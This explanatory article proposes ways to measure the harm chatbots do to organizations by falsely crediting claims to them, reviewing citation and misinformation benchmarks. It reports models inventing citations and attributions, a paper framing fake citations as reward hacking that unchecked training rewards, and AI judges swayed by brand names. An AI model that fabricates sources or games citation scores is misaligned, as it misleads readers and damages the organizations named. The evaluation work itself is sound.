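Other tests check whether the cited page supports the claim. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models as research agents, which run many searches and write a report with citations. For the models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, at least 94% of links worked, but the page supported the claim in 39% (GPT-5 Mini) to 77% (Claude Opus 4.5) of cases. When the researchers raised GPT-5.4's limit on searches and other tool calls from 2 to 150, its support rate fell from 79% to 17%.

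A failed check of this kind isn't always a false attribution. The researchers counted a claim as unsupported if the page contradicted it or didn't mention it, or if the AI judge was unsure. They also applied a citation at the end of a passage to every uncited sentence before it, so a newspaper cited for the last sentence could count as the source of four others that few readers would credit to it.

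The closest test to this problem measures whether models can identify who said something. In *Attribution Bias in Large Language Models*, Berman, Chang and colleagues (2026) built two sets of nearly 8,000 quotations each, one balanced by the authors' fame and race, the other by fame, race and gender. They gave the quotations to 11 models without web search and recorded whether each model named the right author, a wrong one or nobody. Even when asked directly for the author, the best models were right only about a quarter of the time. All the models were more accurate for white authors, and accuracy rose with fame.

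The researchers also asked the models to summarize the context of each quotation, without asking for an author. On the set balanced by race and gender, GPT-5.1 named the right author for 13.0% of quotations and nobody for about 58%, which leaves about 29% where it named someone else. Kimi-K2.5 named the right author for 16.4% and nobody for about 34%, leaving about 49% where it named someone else. A ranking by accuracy would put Kimi-K2.5 ahead, even though it named the wrong author far more often. Some of the wrong names may be harmless, because the software counted any name that looked like an author's. The test covers individuals, so its rates can't be applied to newspapers or charities.

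Two benchmarks from November 2026 classify errors in more detail. In *How Are Citations Wrong?*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) labelled 1,453 scientific citations as correct or as one of nine types of error. *LaunderBench* (2026) measures how often research agents mistake hearsay for first-hand testimony, and how often they present a poorly sourced claim as established fact. It uses invented people and organizations so that models can't answer from memory. Categories like these could distinguish a careless paraphrase from an invented report, a difference that matters a great deal to the source.

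### Authority and harm in VEX-Bench

In *VEX-Bench*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied how much work AI-written misinformation makes for fact-checkers. They had seven models write 5,880 misleading articles and rated each article from 1 to 5 on five scales: how checkable it was, how much harm it could do, how much institutional authority it invoked, how much it resembled real journalism, and how much effort it would take to check.

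The authority scale measures how heavily an article relies on other organizations' names, which matters to the organizations named. An article scores 1 if it comes from an unknown outlet and cites no real institutions, and 5 if it appears under an authoritative name and cites many real ones. The human raters and the main AI judge agreed more closely on this scale than on any other, with a Krippendorff's alpha of at least 0.8, so evaluators can measure this use of names quite reliably.

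The harm scale does not measure harm to the organizations falsely named as sources. The judge looks for a "specific harmful action that could follow from believing" the article, such as refusing a vaccine or selling shares. An institution can lose trust even if no one takes such an action, for example when readers reject the claim but think the institution made it.

One of the published examples is an article on interest rates, credited to the Federal Reserve's press office and Bloomberg's news desk. An AI fact-checker confirmed that all nine people, institutions and contact details it checked were real, but it found support for only one of five claims. The article reported that a Federal Reserve governor, Michelle Bowman, had dissented in a 9–1 vote, when the vote was unanimous. A test that only checks whether the named organizations exist would give this article a perfect score. The phone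 number was also real, so readers could have called the Federal Reserve about a statement it never issued.

The researchers asked for misinformation, so their results don't show how often such articles appear in ordinary use. The articles named mostly real institutions but mostly invented individuals, much like the websites that attributed invented experts to EFF.

### Two models with the same accuracy

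In a hypothetical example, models A and B each give 1,000 answers and make a factual error in 80 of them. Model A attributes 20 of its errors to real organizations that never made the claim, and model B attributes 60. Both models are 92% accurate, so an accuracy test ranks them equal, even though model B falsely attributes claims to organizations three times as often.

*ERRORQUAKE* (2026) graded the severity of errors by 21 models on a nine-level scale and found that models with matched accuracy could differ about tenfold in how often they made catastrophic errors. It did not examine harm to sources.

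### Building a measure

A measure of the cost to sources could start with the false-attribution rate:

false-attribution rate = false attributions ÷ all attributions

The rate of false attribution can mislead when models credit different numbers of claims to named organizations. Suppose model A makes 20 false attributions and model B makes 60. If each credits 400 claims, their rates are 5% and 15%. If model A credits only 100 claims and model B credits 1,000, the rates become 20% and 6%, and model B looks better despite making more false attributions. Evaluators should therefore also report the number of false attributions per 1,000 answers.

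The next step is to weight each false attribution by how much damage it is likely to do:

cost of one false attribution = audience × believability × severity

Audience is the number of people who see the answer. Believability is the share of them who think the source made the claim, whether or not they think the claim is true. Severity is the harm to the source for each person who thinks so. Suppose 1,000 people see a wrong football score credited to the BBC, 90% believe the BBC reported it, and the severity is 1. Multiplying the three gives a total harm of 900. If 200 people see an invented BBC report that a clinic committed fraud, half believe the BBC reported it, and the severity is 24, the total harm is 2,400.

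The weights given to different severities can decide which model looks worse. Medical researchers have scored severity in several ways. *A doctrine-grounded visual question answering dataset for Tactical Combat Casualty Care* (2026) gives minor, serious and critical errors weights of 1, 2 and 3. *First, do NOHARM* (2025) gives mild, moderate and severe harms weights of 1, 8 and 24, chosen because they kept the ranking of models stable. *Medical Fine-Tuning Reshapes, Not Reduces, Patient-Facing AI Risk* (2026) uses the worst error in each response instead of adding severities, because a rating of 4 isn't twice as bad as a rating of 2.

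Suppose model A makes 14 mild false attributions and 6 severe ones, while model B makes 59 mild ones and 1 severe one. All of them have the same audience and are equally believable.

| Severity scale | Model A | Model B | Worse for sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild 1, severe 3 | 32 | 62 | Model B |
| Mild 1, severe 24 | 158 | 83 | Model A |
| Worst case only | Severe | Severe | Tie |

No experiment could show which row is right, because the scales reflect different judgments about how many small wrongs equal a large one. Evaluators should publish the results under at least two scales and say so if the ranking changes.

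Adding up the cost for each source separately then shows whether the damage is concentrated. Sixty false attributions spread over 60 organizations may do little to any of them, but 60 that all name one hospice could ruin it. Alipoormolabashi, Patel and Balasubramanian (2025), in *Quantifying Misattribution Unfairness in Authorship Attribution*, offer a way to measure this. They studied software that ranks the likely authors of an anonymous text, and counted how often each person appeared among the top k candidates for texts they had not written:

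index = sum of max(0, cⱼ − E) ÷ (k × (Q − E))

Here cⱼ is the number of times author j appears in the top k, E is the number expected by chance and Q is the number of texts tested. The index is 0 if no author appears more than E times, and 1 if the same k authors appear every time. One system ranked its most affected author in the top ten 39 times as often as expected. Accuracy was again a poor guide to fairness, as a system called LUAR placed the right blogger in its top eight 97% of the time but was the second most unfair of five systems to bloggers.

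A source's share of correct credits is a better baseline for a chatbot than chance, because people ask about the BBC far more often than about a hospice. If a hospice receives 1% of model B's correct credits, we would expect it to receive about 0.6 of the 60 false ones, so 12 would be 20 times the expected number. For very small organizations, the expected number is close to zero and a single false credit can change the ratio greatly, so the raw count is needed too.

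The last step covers recurrence. After a source complains, evaluators can repeat the original question and reworded versions of it over several weeks, and record the share of answers, r, that make essentially the same false attribution:

cost to one source = (1 + r) × the sum of the costs of its false attributions

The cost stays the same if the provider fixes the problem (r = 0) and doubles if every answer repeats the error. Doubling is an arbitrary penalty, but some penalty is reasonable because a provider that knows about an error can prevent it more easily. Google's AI Overview, for example, repeated its main accusations against two German publishers after they complained.

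| Input | How to obtain it | Measured or guessed |
|---|---|---|
| False-attribution rate | Check credited claims against the source's records | Measured, except where records are incomplete |
| Audience | The provider's logs | Measured, but only by the provider |
| Believability | Experiments with readers | Measurable, but a guess for now |
| Severity | Ratings by a panel | A judgement |
| Concentration | False attributions counted by source | Measured, once evaluators agree on a baseline |
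| Recurrence | Repeated questions after a complaint | Measured |

Multiplying a guess by a judgement can make the total look more precise than it is. For now, the unweighted counts are the most trustworthy, and sources would learn a good deal even if a provider published only those.

### Why the measure needs a score for correct credit

A developer could eliminate the harm by training its model never to name a source, but the false-attribution rate would then be undefined, since it would be zero divided by zero. The risk-weighted score in *A doctrine-grounded visual question answering dataset for Tactical Combat Casualty Care* is likewise undefined for a model that answers nothing, so the paper recommends reporting it with the share of questions answered.

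Sources also lose out when chatbots don't credit them. In the study by Suzgun and colleagues, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o mini never cited the BBC, and GPT-5 did so in 0.2% of answers, although every question came from a BBC story. The BBC restricts AI crawlers and has threatened legal action against companies that ignore the restrictions, so the companies behind some of these chatbots may have been complying. A measure that counted only false citations would give the chatbots a perfect score for their treatment of the BBC, even though they gave it almost no credit.

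The measure therefore needs a second score:

correct credit = claims credited to the right source ÷ claims that should have a credit

The easiest way to measure false attribution is to give the model a fixed set of documents, so the evaluator knows where each claim came from. Common knowledge, such as the capital of France, would not count. A model that never names a source would score zero.

The two scores should be kept separate, because a newspaper falsely named as the source of a rape allegation gains nothing when the same model credits a hundred other articles correctly. *First, do NOHARM* combines the appropriateness and completeness of a model's medical advice in a single figure, which is reasonable there because both affect the same patient.

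A model with access to its sources doesn't have to sacrifice one score for the other, because it seldom has to choose between guessing a source and naming none. When Berman and colleagues included the quotation and its author in the prompt, GPT-5.1 failed to name the right author in only about 4% of its summaries.

Developers could game the pair in the other direction by padding answers with safe credits. "According to NASA, the Moon orbits the Earth" is correct but useless, and it lowers the false-attribution rate. *Does Finetuning with Scientific Data Increase Hallucinations?* (2026) notes that a model can get more valid citations by producing more citations, so it holds all models to the same expected coverage. Counting false attributions per 1,000 answers also helps, because padding doesn't reduce that number.

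Using the score for correct credit to reward models could teach them to invent more citations if nobody checked the citations. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) points out that an invented citation looks as well supported as a real one to an evaluator who doesn't look it up, and that most training pipelines don't check citations because doing so is expensive.

### Who should set severity

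AI companies have an interest in low severity ratings and sources in high ones. A publisher suing a provider or negotiating a licence gains from describing every error as severe. Even without money at stake, an organization may be more sensitive about its name than its readers are. The Dutch broadcaster NOS, for example, objected to a chatbot's phrase "positive steps" on climate change.

An outsider can't rate severity without the source's help, because the damage depends on what the source does, as it did for Campact. The source could supply evidence, and a panel with no stake in the outcome could give the rating. The evidence could include a published policy that the false claim contradicts, letters from readers, or the hours staff spent searching an archive. Such records are harder to exaggerate than a general statement that trust has suffered.

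The panel would also need fixed examples for each level. *Medical Fine-Tuning Reshapes, Not Reduces, Patient-Facing AI Risk* gives "stop your insulin" as an example of the highest severity and advice to try a saline rinse as an example of the lowest. For harm to sources, a wrong publication date might be a 1, an invented but unremarkable news story a 3, and an invented rape allegation a 5. Some cases would still need individual decisions. *Almost Human, Except When It Matters* (2026), a test of voice assistants, weights errors from 1 for a minor inconvenience to 10 for a threat to life. It sets the weight of 18 items by hand and records a reason for each.

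### Small organizations missing from the tests

Test designers prefer famous sources because those sources' records are easy to check. Suzgun and colleagues chose the BBC partly because search engines index it well, and they expect chatbots to do worse with less prominent outlets. Berman and colleagues left out authors with fewer than about 1,000 Google results.

Evidence from academic papers suggests that such choices hide the worst results. *Dreaming Up Authors* (2026) asked three models to name the people who wrote papers in eight disciplines, and all three invented authors more often for less-cited papers. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* describes an earlier study of 3,451 references from four models, which found that more than 80% of references were false when the prompt mentioned lower-income countries.

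These studies show whose work models get wrong, but the false credit may go to other organizations. A model that fails to identify the local paper that broke a story may credit the BBC. A good evaluation would therefore include questions about small organizations' work and record every organization named in the answers. It could sample equal numbers of organizations from several size bands, much as Berman and colleagues balanced their authors by fame.

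Weighting by audience size is also biased against small organizations. A false claim that reaches 1,000 people is trivial for the BBC, but those people could include most of a hospice's donors. Dividing the audience by the number of people who normally deal with the source would correct for this. A hospice can easily count its donors, but the provider can't tell from its logs how many of them saw the answer.

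### AI judges and famous names

Checking thousands of attributions by hand is slow, so evaluators increasingly use AI models as judges. Liu and colleagues found that all eight models they tested struggled most with citation errors that require understanding what the source meant. Letting the models reason first helped them much more in naming the type of error than in deciding whether a citation was wrong.

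A judge may also trust a claim because of the name attached to it. Liao and Cao (2026), in *Brand-as-Memory*, gave screenshots of news articles to vision-language models, which read images as well as text, and asked whether the source was credible. They separately varied the newspaper's name at the top of the page and the quality of the article's evidence. In the model they studied most closely, the name affected the verdict about 1.8 times as much as the evidence did. That model rated a poorly sourced article under a respected name as credible and a well-sourced one under a tabloid's name as not credible. The name had a larger effect than the evidence in five of the seven models tested.

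This is only partial evidence of how a judge would respond to "according to the BBC". The effect came from names, logos and web addresses that identified the publisher, and a reference to an authority within the article had almost no effect in any of the seven models. Asking a model whether a source is credible also invites it to consider the source's reputation. However, Liao and Cao cite work by Mohammad Aflah Khan and colleagues, who found that text-only models' preferences for certain sources could outweigh content and persist despite instructions to ignore them.

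If a judge has this bias, it could accept an invented BBC story because the BBC is usually right. The measure would then undercount false attributions to trusted organizations. The Gemini 3.1-based judge in VEX-Bench showed a related weakness, giving too much credit to articles with many institutional references.

Instructions can reduce the problem. In Liao and Cao's main test, a one-sentence instruction to judge by the evidence and ignore the outlet cut the effect by 89%. Removing the name is safer. An evaluator can replace "the BBC" with "the source" in both the claim and the cited page, ask the judge whether the page supports the claim, and use ordinary software to check that the page belongs to the BBC. The name can't be removed when rating severity, because the rater has to know which organization was named. People could do those ratings, since they would have to rate only the false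 attributions, which for model B are 60 out of 1,000 answers.
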